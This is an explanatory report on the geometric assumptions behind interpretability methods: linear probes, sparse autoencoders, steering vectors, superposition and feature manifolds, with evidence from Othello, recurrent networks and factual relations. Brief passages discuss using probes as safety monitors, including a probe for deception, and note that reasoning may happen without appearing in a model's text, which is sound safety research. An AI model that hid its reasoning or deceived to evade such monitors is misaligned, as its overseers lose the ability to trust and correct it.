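# The geometric assumptions behind language-model interpretability, and how well they hold

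## Activations, features and the three geometric claims

Language-model interpretability is the study of what happens inside a language model as it processes text. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it, producing long lists of numbers, called activations, along the way. Most interpretability methods either extract information from these lists or change them to alter what the model does. Each list is also a point in space, with one coordinate per number, so the activations from many texts form a cloud of points. Each method works only if that cloud, or some part of it, has a certain shape. This report examines what shape current methods require and whether activations have it.

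The answer matters for safety work as well as for theory. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss problems, because more of the reasoning now happens without appearing in the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted simple activation readers from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors. But raw activations are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*), so anyone who wants to read them has to assume some structure first.

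### From a sentence to a prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts a text such as "Mud covered the bank" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token. The model has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and the row for "bank" is the token embedding of "bank". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of a row at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The row for "bank" is the same in every text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares it to a context-free definition, which leaves open whether the bank holds money or borders a river.

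The four embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that at the position of "bank" it can bring in something from "Mud". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. If h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer k, then after two layers the residual stream holds

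h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂.

The formula leaves out a rescaling step that models apply before each part. Here, an activation is the vector h at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

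Each part of a layer applies one matrix to the residual stream to get its input, and another to produce what it adds back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could therefore rotate the entire space, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour. The individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore need not mean anything. The space inside an MLP cannot be rotated freely in this way, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate (each neuron) separately, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few of today's tools work with neurons. Most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or a second model that describes activations in words.

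### The linear algebra, in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to illustrate the ideas behind these tools. The vector (3, 4) can be seen as a point or as the arrow from the origin to that point, and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. When one vector has length 1, the inner product measures how far the other extends in its direction. The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular.

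A subspace is a flat set through the origin that contains every sum and multiple of its members. In the plane, each line through the origin is a subspace, and a 4,000-dimensional space has subspaces of every dimension up to 4,000. A linear map is a rule under which adding or scaling inputs adds or scales their outputs in the same way. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (2x, x + y) is linear. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), and these two results determine every other output, so (3, 4) must go to 3·(2, 1) + 4·(0, 1) = (6, 7). Taking the inner product with a fixed vector is also a linear map, with a single number as its output.

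### Three tools

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from activations. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that the inner product of w with the activation, plus b, is positive for one label and negative for the other. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the role of individual layers. A successful probe shows that the property is available in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the method's correlational nature among its criticisms.

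A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that breaks an activation into parts. It learns a list of directions, called atoms, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. There are usually several times more atoms than the activation has dimensions. In the standard form, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the weights in the sum. The penalty drives most of these weights to zero. Beckmann and Queloz note that without it the network could simply copy its input. Researchers then look up the texts on which an atom has its largest weights and try to name what those texts have in common.

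A steering vector changes activations instead of reading them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner and colleagues, 2023) computes one by running a model on a pair of opposite prompts, such as love and hate, and subtracting one activation from the other. Other versions subtract average activations over many examples. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The same vector can be added in any context, but its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the result. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from this dependence.

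### The three claims

All these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions. A feature here is a property of the input that a model may represent, such as sentiment, the language of the text or the day of the week. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a sum. If features 1 and 2 have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. For example, if W₁ is (1, 0), W₂ is (0.6, 0.8), and the strengths are 2 and 1, the activation is (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Features can still be complex functions of the text. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many nonlinear steps, and only the last step, from the feature to the activation, has to be linear.

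For gender, the claim would mean that the same vector leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". Versions of the hypothesis differ in whether they cover all features or only some, and whether they concern reading a feature or changing it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a substantial fraction of the papers that use the term assume the hypothesis to justify probes, autoencoders or steering. They argue that such a claim is definite only once researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

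Superposition is the claim that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is in the thousands it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. With the two directions above, an activation that contains only feature 1 at strength 2 is (2, 0), and its inner product with W₂ is 1.2, although feature 2 is absent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues propose that networks can tolerate this interference when only a few features are active at a time. Using a long list of atoms in a sparse autoencoder assumes something like superposition, since so many atoms would be unnecessary if there were no more features than dimensions.

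The remaining claim is that data or features lie on smooth, low-dimensional surfaces. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, which is roughly a space that looks flat near every point, as the surface of the Earth does. The days of the week suggest why a feature might need one. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, which seven points can match on a circle but not on a straight line. A circle lies in a plane, so it needs two directions instead of one. This does not by itself contradict the other claims, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats such surfaces as compatible with both, because the plane can overlap with the directions of other features and linear maps can still pick out information from it.

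The tools rely on different geometric assumptions. A probe requires activations with different labels to fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary. An autoencoder requires activations to be sums of a few fixed directions, and steering requires a step along v to have much the same meaning from any starting activation. Methods that move along a fitted curve, or count the dimensions of a cloud of activations, require that curve or cloud to be smooth.

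### One feature and the whole cloud

The word "manifold" refers to several different objects in this literature. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) uses "feature manifold" for a low-dimensional part of activation space that corresponds to one concept, in this case positions in the night sky. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, use "activation manifold" for the set of all activations that occur at a layer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same phrase for a much smaller object, a smooth curve or surface fitted through the average activations for each value of one concept. Hu, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, borrow a usage from neuroscience, in which a word's "point-cloud manifold"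 is the set of its activations across different contexts.

One of these objects can be smooth when another is not. Suppose that a plane holds three features, each a straight ray from the origin, and that only one is active at a time. Each feature traces a smooth line, but the cloud is a three-pointed star, which is not smooth at its centre because it does not look like a line there. Mackey and colleagues derive the general result that if activations are sums of a few directions with positive weights, the cloud consists of many flat-sided cones that meet along edges. Such a cloud is a stratified space, one assembled from smooth pieces that can join at sharp places. A smooth cloud can also contain a feature that is not smooth. A flat sheet is smooth everywhere, but a feature whose values trace a figure eight on it is not smooth where it crosses itself.

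Token embeddings need separate treatment because they form a finite table. The table has exactly one point for "bank" and nothing between that point and its neighbours. A finite set of points can lie near a surface but cannot fill it. After the first attention step, "bank" has a different activation for each context that the model distinguishes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 2 × 10⁴² strings of nine tokens could precede it, though most are nonsense. Because the layers combine the embeddings nonlinearly, a jagged pattern in the table may persist in later layers or disappear, and we cannot tell which from measurements on the table alone.

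### Tidy answers from false assumptions

These distinctions matter more because the methods usually do not fail visibly when their assumptions are false. For example, a feature might be present in the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sign of the product of the two coordinates gives the feature exactly, but no straight line separates the two pairs, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four points correctly. A researcher who saw only that score of 75 per cent might conclude that the model represents the feature weakly. A probe can also score well without detecting the feature it was trained to find. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe for parts of speech may succeed by picking up word frequency, which correlates with them.

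Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, since training returns a list of atoms for any cloud of points, curved or straight. When steering changes a model's behaviour, Barez and colleagues accept the change as evidence of causal influence. But they add that the vector may act on several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, so successful steering does not show that the feature is a straight direction.

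Methods designed for curved features are no more reliable. A smooth closed curve can be fitted through the average activations of the seven weekdays wherever those averages lie. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) points out that such a fit doesn't show whether points on the curve between two days represent intermediate values of the concept, or whether the curve merely connects separate states with nothing meaningful in between.

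## What it means for a feature to be represented linearly

The claim that features are directions has several versions, and evidence against one may not count against another. Much later work starts from Elhage and colleagues' version, which splits the claim into two properties. Decomposability means that an activation can be described in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, as described in the previous section. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to favour linear representations because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, while extracting a feature stored in another format takes more layers.

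Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Suppose that a model represents a feature of strength z by the activation (z, z²). Strengths of 0, 1 and 2 give (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which do not lie on a line, so the representation is not linear if z is the only feature. But if z² counts as a second feature, the activation is z·(1, 0) + z²·(0, 1), which is linear in the two features.

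The claim that models represent features as directions needs a definition of "feature" that does not mention directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three. If any function of the input counts, then each coordinate of the activation is itself a feature, and every representation is trivially linear. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything that a model has discovered and people have not. The paper was written with the third definition in mind, which says that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper calls this definition slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply because checking it requires a larger network than the one under study.

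### All features or only some

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separated two readings of the claim that features are directions and argued that the evidence for them is very unequal. In the strong form, all the features that a network uses are directions, so a single exception would refute it. In the weak form, some features are directions. Smith called the weak form well supported in the essay, but granted in a later comment that the evidence shows something closer to "more than zero" features being directions.

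Much work with sparse autoencoders also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that each direction stands for something people can understand in isolation. Smith points out that this is independent of the strong form. A network might store a counter for an internal loop along a single direction, and nobody could interpret it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Together, the two assumptions imply that a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. Some AI safety proposals depend on this hypothesis because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe.

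Smith objects that a longer list of features can be a worse description of a model. If a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape, an autoencoder with enough capacity may learn nine atoms, one for each combination. Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on knowledge it does not store as a separate item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because of a deep search through possible continuations. The ranking appears somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not be stored in any single place.

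The chess case shows only that such systems are possible. AlphaZero runs its search as an explicit procedure around its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But in a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that its title should have said "is wrong". The main reason was that explaining a model's understanding of a concept by the activation of a feature leads to a regress, since something must still explain how the feature comes to mean that concept. This is a good argument against treating a list of named features as an explanation of understanding, but it does not show that any feature fails to be a direction. Smith considers a version of the hypothesis without monosemanticity more defensible, though still doubtful.

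### Storing a feature and reading it

Even for a single feature, the word "linear" can describe how the model stores it or how one can read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate hypotheses. Linear representation is the equation

f = Az,

where z is the list of feature strengths for a text, f is the activation, and the columns of the matrix A are the representation vectors. This is the sum from Elhage and colleagues in matrix notation. It implies that the activation depends on nothing except the features, so two texts with equal feature strengths but different activations would refute it. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a probe vector whose inner product with the activation comes within a chosen error ε of the feature's strength, for every text in a chosen set. It fails if no such vector exists.

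The two directions from the earlier example show the difference. Call the features "cat", with the representation vector (1, 0), and "happy", with (0.6, 0.8). At strengths of 2 and 1, they give the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its inner product with the representation vector of "cat" is 2.6, which is too high because "happy" interferes. The probe vector (1, −0.75) removes the error:

1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.

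Similarly, the probe (0, 1.25) gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the correct strength of "happy". Both probes give the exact strengths of their features in any combination, because each has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's. The representation vectors do not have to be perpendicular.

Representation vectors and probes are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but confusing them has practical consequences. Adding the representation vector of "cat", (1, 0), to an activation raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Steering instead with the "cat" probe, (1, −0.75), raises the reading for "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers the reading for "happy" by about 0.94. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the difference to how the vectors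 change when the coordinates change. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, the representation vector of "cat" becomes (2, 0), but its probe must become (0.5, −0.75) to give the same readings.

In high dimensions, a feature's representation vector and probe vector can differ much more. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which each feature's representation vector is nearly perpendicular to its own probe vector, while the representation vectors of different features are nearly parallel. They do this by adding one long vector to all the representation vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probe vectors. These additions largely determine the vectors' directions but barely change the probes' readings. This cannot happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, because each probe vector must then almost coincide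 with its feature's representation vector. The result matters for sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to compute the strength of each atom and another to rebuild the activation. Researchers have disagreed about which set contains a feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature has both a probe direction and a representation direction, which can differ.

A feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Suppose that three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and that only one is active at a time. Anyone who knows the directions can recover the features fully from which ray an activation lies on and how far out it is. But a linear probe that reads one feature exactly would have to be perpendicular to the other two directions, and the only such vector in the plane is (0, 0). If some error is tolerable, linear probes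 can read many more features than there are dimensions, though they need more dimensions than nonlinear methods do.

The converse also fails. In the example of the curve (z, z²), the probe (1, 0) reads z perfectly. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a feature is accessible, but it doesn't show whether the activation is a sum of fixed directions.

### Concepts as differences between words

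In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch said that he set out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis was true, but soon turned to working out what it meant. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings and prove how they are related. They analyze the last step of a model, which scores each token y in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of its output vector γ(y) with the final activation, λ.

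Their subspace form is about pairs of words that differ in one concept. It holds for gender if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man"), and the difference for every other pair that differs only in gender are all positive multiples of one vector g.

The measurement form is that a linear probe can read off the probability of a concept. At the last layer it follows from the subspace form. The sum in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

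log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = αλ · g.

The positive number α can differ between pairs, but the probe vector g is the same for all of them. Training a probe on labelled texts may not recover g. For example, if the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as evidence for "male".

The intervention form requires a vector v that, when added to λ, changes one concept without changing any others that can vary freely alongside it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, since a word cannot undergo both changes. To change gender but not language, v must have a positive inner product with g and an inner product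 of zero with g′, the direction for English to French. The form fails if g is a linear combination of the separable concepts' directions, because every vector that shifts gender then also shifts at least one of those concepts.

In the terms of the cat example, g is a probe vector and v is a representation vector. To make them coincide, Park and colleagues change how angles are measured. Training does not determine the angles, because multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and the final activations by the transpose of its inverse leaves the scores exactly the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose a causal inner product, which is defined as one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

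In the cat example, we can replace each activation's two coordinates with its two probe readings. "Cat" then has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0, 1), and these are also their probe vectors in the new coordinates. The ordinary inner product in the new coordinates is a causal inner product in the old ones. Under such an inner product, the same vector can be used both to measure a concept and to intervene on it, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

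The choice is not unique. Doubling the second reading would keep "cat" and "happy" perpendicular, and in d dimensions there are d free numbers of this kind. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. In their experiments they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This is based on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words.

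They found that concepts they expected to be separable were nearly perpendicular under this inner product in LLaMA-2. This is weaker support than it may seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi, 2024) reports the same pattern "practically everywhere", including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Random vectors in high dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues also note that rescaling by the covariance can produce this result even for concepts that are not separable.

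The theorems also cover only the last layer, whereas most probing and steering takes place in earlier layers. Not every feature comes in pairs, either. For example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and being about the bridge has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to some features without opposites, including whether a word refers to an animal.

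Lee and colleagues offer a simpler link between the forms that works at any layer. If one measures a feature by the inner product with its own steering vector v, adding αv raises the measurement by α times the squared length of v. But this does not guarantee that the measurements of other features stay the same. In the cat example, adding (1, 0) raises the inner product with the representation vector of "happy" by 0.6, although the strength of "happy" has not changed.

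### Features with more than one dimension

The definitions so far give each feature a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, argued that this is too restrictive, citing features such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The 2025 conference version is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The added word matters because a feature can need several dimensions and still be linear in a useful sense.

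In response to their work, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the earlier definition had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly. Features behave linearly if their vectors add when they occur together, and if each vector gets longer without changing direction as its feature becomes more intense.

Suppose a model represents spring, summer, autumn and winter by (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A strong reference to summer might be (0, 2) and a faint one (0, 0.5). The angle represents the season and the length represents the intensity, so the second condition holds even though no single direction captures the season. If the language of the text adds its own vector in other dimensions, the first condition holds as well. A researcher who wants to detect only summer can still look for one direction. But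 no fixed steering vector shifts every season to the next, because changing spring to summer requires adding (−1, 1) and changing summer to autumn requires adding (−1, −1).

Olah's version would be false if doubling the length of a vector changed what it meant. Lee and colleagues cite an example from an older type of network, in which the representations of a token's position form concentric layers. Olah considers this kind of failure much more serious than features having extra dimensions. Most interpretability methods could adapt to features that occupy planes, but if addition and scaling didn't hold, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, including how to interpret a network's weights.

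If a feature can have several dimensions, two unrelated features could be counted as one, because together they span a plane. *Notes on Geometry Papers* explains that Engels and colleagues avoid this by excluding features that they can break down into smaller ones. For example, two coordinates that vary independently are better described as two features. The coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 do not vary independently, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Olah also suggests looking for meaningful intermediate points. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single continuous feature for the days of the week over seven separate directions.

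### Whether anything could refute the weak form

A feature on a circle counts against the strong form if features must be single directions, but it does not contradict the weak form. Lee and colleagues argue that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that it was not one of the "some" features the hypothesis was about. They doubt that such a claim should be called a hypothesis, though use of the term is growing quickly. By December 2025 they had counted 612 papers that use it, 447 of them from that year.

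Taken literally, the weak form claims only that at least one feature in some network is a direction. This could have been false, but one good example is enough to establish it, and there are now many. These examples don't show that the next feature a researcher studies will be a direction, or that the same feature will be one in the next model. A paper that cites the weak form to justify using a probe or an autoencoder therefore still needs evidence that the features it studies are directions in the model it studies.

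This is why Lee and colleagues want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Earlier results show why the feature and dataset matter. Researchers who trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they redefined the feature as "my piece" or "your piece", accuracy reached 99 per cent. When only the data changed, accuracy on analogy questions using GloVe word embeddings went from 75 per cent in one test to less than 30 per cent in a larger one.

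Their definition also separates a claim about how a feature is formed from a claim about how it is used. The first, which probes test, is that for some matrix W and constant b, Wh + b predicts the feature's true value from the activation h with an average loss of at most ε over the chosen dataset. The second, which interventions test, is that changing h in a specified way changes the model's output as a change in the feature should.

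This makes individual claims testable, with some gaps. A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the results can still avoid refutation. The average also has to be taken over new texts, because a linear probe in 4,000 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts. More fundamentally, the formation claim is about accessibility. The curve (z, z²) satisfies it with no error, so testing the claim does not show whether activations are sums of fixed directions. Testing the use claim does not show this either, unless the specified intervention adds a fixed vector.

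The repair also limits each claim to one specific feature, as Lee and colleagues intend, so on its own it produces a list of local findings. For a general hypothesis, researchers would have to specify which combinations of model, layer, feature and data give linear representations. Lee and colleagues describe one candidate, from work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo. Relations such as country and capital, whose members often occur together in the training text, tended to have linear representations, while rarer pairings such as company and chief executive did not. This hypothesis is testable because the pattern could fail to hold in another model, although Lee and colleagues stress that the cause remains unknown.

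Another option is to claim that some proportion of the features a model uses, say nine-tenths, are linearly accessible at some layer. To test this, researchers would have to sample those features without favouring the ones that linear methods find easily. That again requires a definition of "feature" that does not depend on directions.

Some methods require more general claims about linearity than others. Monitoring a model with a single probe for deception requires one local claim to hold on the kind of text being monitored. An autoencoder trained to break down every activation at a layer relies on sums of directions describing most of what that layer contains. A safety case based on a complete catalogue of features requires both the strong form and monosemanticity. Smith similarly distinguishes looking for examples of worrying behaviour, where finding some features can be enough, from guaranteeing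 that there is none.

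## Evidence for and against linear representation

The oldest evidence that features are directions comes from analogies between words. To complete "France is to Paris as Spain is to ...", researchers subtracted the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris", added the vector for "Spain", and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. GloVe word vectors did well on an early test of this kind but much worse on a larger one, BATS. Some relations therefore had a shared direction, but many others did not. GloVe computes its vectors from counts of which words occur near each other and gives each word a single vector regardless of context, so these results are more relevant to token embeddings than to activations.

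### The Othello board

A small transformer called OthelloGPT provided much more direct evidence. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a row. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The model has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Nonlinear probes could recover the colour of the disc on each square from these activations, but linear probes could not, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

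Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". This relabelling, described earlier, raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75 per cent to more than 99. Nonlinear probes trained on the colour labels peaked at 98.7 per cent. Always guessing a square's most likely state at that point in the game gives about 62 per cent, and a linear probe on an untrained network gets 34 to 37 per cent.

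A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on Black's turn or to the opponent on White's turn. Its colour therefore depends on the combination of two features, whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. This is the same pattern as the earlier example of four points that no straight line could separate, and both features can be directions even though colour is not.

A probe vector may not work as a steering vector, so Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they picked a square and added a probe vector at every layer to change the square's state, for example from "yours" to "mine". They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, while Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method reduced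 it to 0.12. Removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Late in the game, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the full board, so the model probably has a second way of finding them that does not depend on the full board. Changing the model's representation of the board still changes its predictions at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors.

Researchers have since found directions for many features in language models. Lee and colleagues list studies of sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness, political perspective and sycophancy, among others. Several of these studies read the feature and also changed the model's behaviour by adding a vector. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that the effect varies between texts and is unreliable for many behaviours. The listed studies cover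 models with up to 70 billion parameters, as well as Claude 3 Sonnet, but no models released after 2024.

### When a probe fails

The Othello case shows why a failed linear probe is hard to interpret. The model may represent the feature nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. A defender of the strong form, which says that all features are directions, can always suggest that another definition would have worked. For Othello, separate evidence supports the new definition. Some of the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

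A convincing counterexample to linear representation has to identify the code the network uses instead. Csordás, Manning and colleagues did this for gated recurrent units (GRUs) in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). GRUs are an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single vector. They trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. Even the smallest GRU repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without a mistake.

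The smallest networks store a token's position by the size of its vector. For example, let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and let the network store the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of its size. The four possible sequences then give these states:

- bb: (0, 1.1)
- ba: (0.1, 1)
- ab: (1, 0.1)
- aa: (1.1, 0)

The four points lie on a straight line in this order. A cut at the middle of the line separates the sequences that start with b from those that start with a. But the second token alternates along the line, so no linear probe can decode the second token. The network can recover both tokens by identifying the larger component, subtracting it and decoding what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

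They tested three hypotheses by trying to replace tokens in the stored sequence. The first was that each position has its own subspace, and the second that each pair of neighbouring positions does. The third was the onion code, under which replacing a token means adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the percentage of replacements that worked under each hypothesis.

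| Dimensions of the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion code | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion replacement also works in the large networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for one comes from the two smallest network sizes, where both linear methods fail. Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the search for subspaces was too weak for small networks. It succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their previous outputs as input and so could not peel off one token at a time.

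This is a counterexample to the strong form, but a narrower one than the word "nonlinear" suggests. In the simplified example, the state is still a sum of fixed vectors, (1, 0) for "a in first place" and (0.1, 0) for "a in second place", so the equation f = Az holds, with strengths of 0 or 1. Linear accessibility fails, and so does the idea that a vector's direction identifies the feature and its length gives the intensity.

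It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. The onion code appeared only when a network had little capacity for its task, and it suits tokens that the network needs in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn such codes, but suspect they could, because transformers have to fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream.

### Common facts and rare ones

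A different kind of exception comes from factual relations in transformers. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the activation for the musician to a final activation that predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one linear map could replace all the layers in between for every musician. If s is the musician's activation at a middle layer, the approximation is

o ≈ Ws + b,

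where o is the final activation. To find W, they measured how o responds to small changes in s and averaged the results over several examples. Such a map worked for more than 80 per cent of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30 per cent of stars and their constellations.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. For two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, they searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts over whole documents. They scored each relation by how often they could use its map to change the model's answer, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar".

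The score correlated more strongly with how often the two terms occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the first term (0.66) or the second (0.59). Average scores exceeded 90 per cent once the terms had occurred together about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps at that point, so the amount of training doesn't explain the pattern.

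In most relations, accuracy and linearity rise together, so this could simply mean that models know common facts better. The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. Given five examples, the larger OLMo model names the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the linear map changes its answer only 44 per cent of the time. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training text. Of the 24 relations, only one other, between products and companies, showed such a large gap, and it is also rare in the training text.

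These cases are weaker counterexamples than the onion code because nobody has identified what the model does instead. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether rare relations are less linear or just harder to find with current methods. The link with frequency is a correlation, and to test whether it is causal, researchers would need to train models on texts in which they had changed how often the terms occur together.

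The test also uses a looser sense of "linear" than the claim that features are directions. The matrix W can rotate and stretch the space, so a relation can pass the test even if no single vector can be added to every musician's representation to get the right instrument's. Passing the test therefore does not show that adding a fixed steering vector would work.

### Why training might produce directions

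Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that predicting the next token with a softmax favours linear representations regardless of the network's architecture. In their simplified model of language, each token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open.

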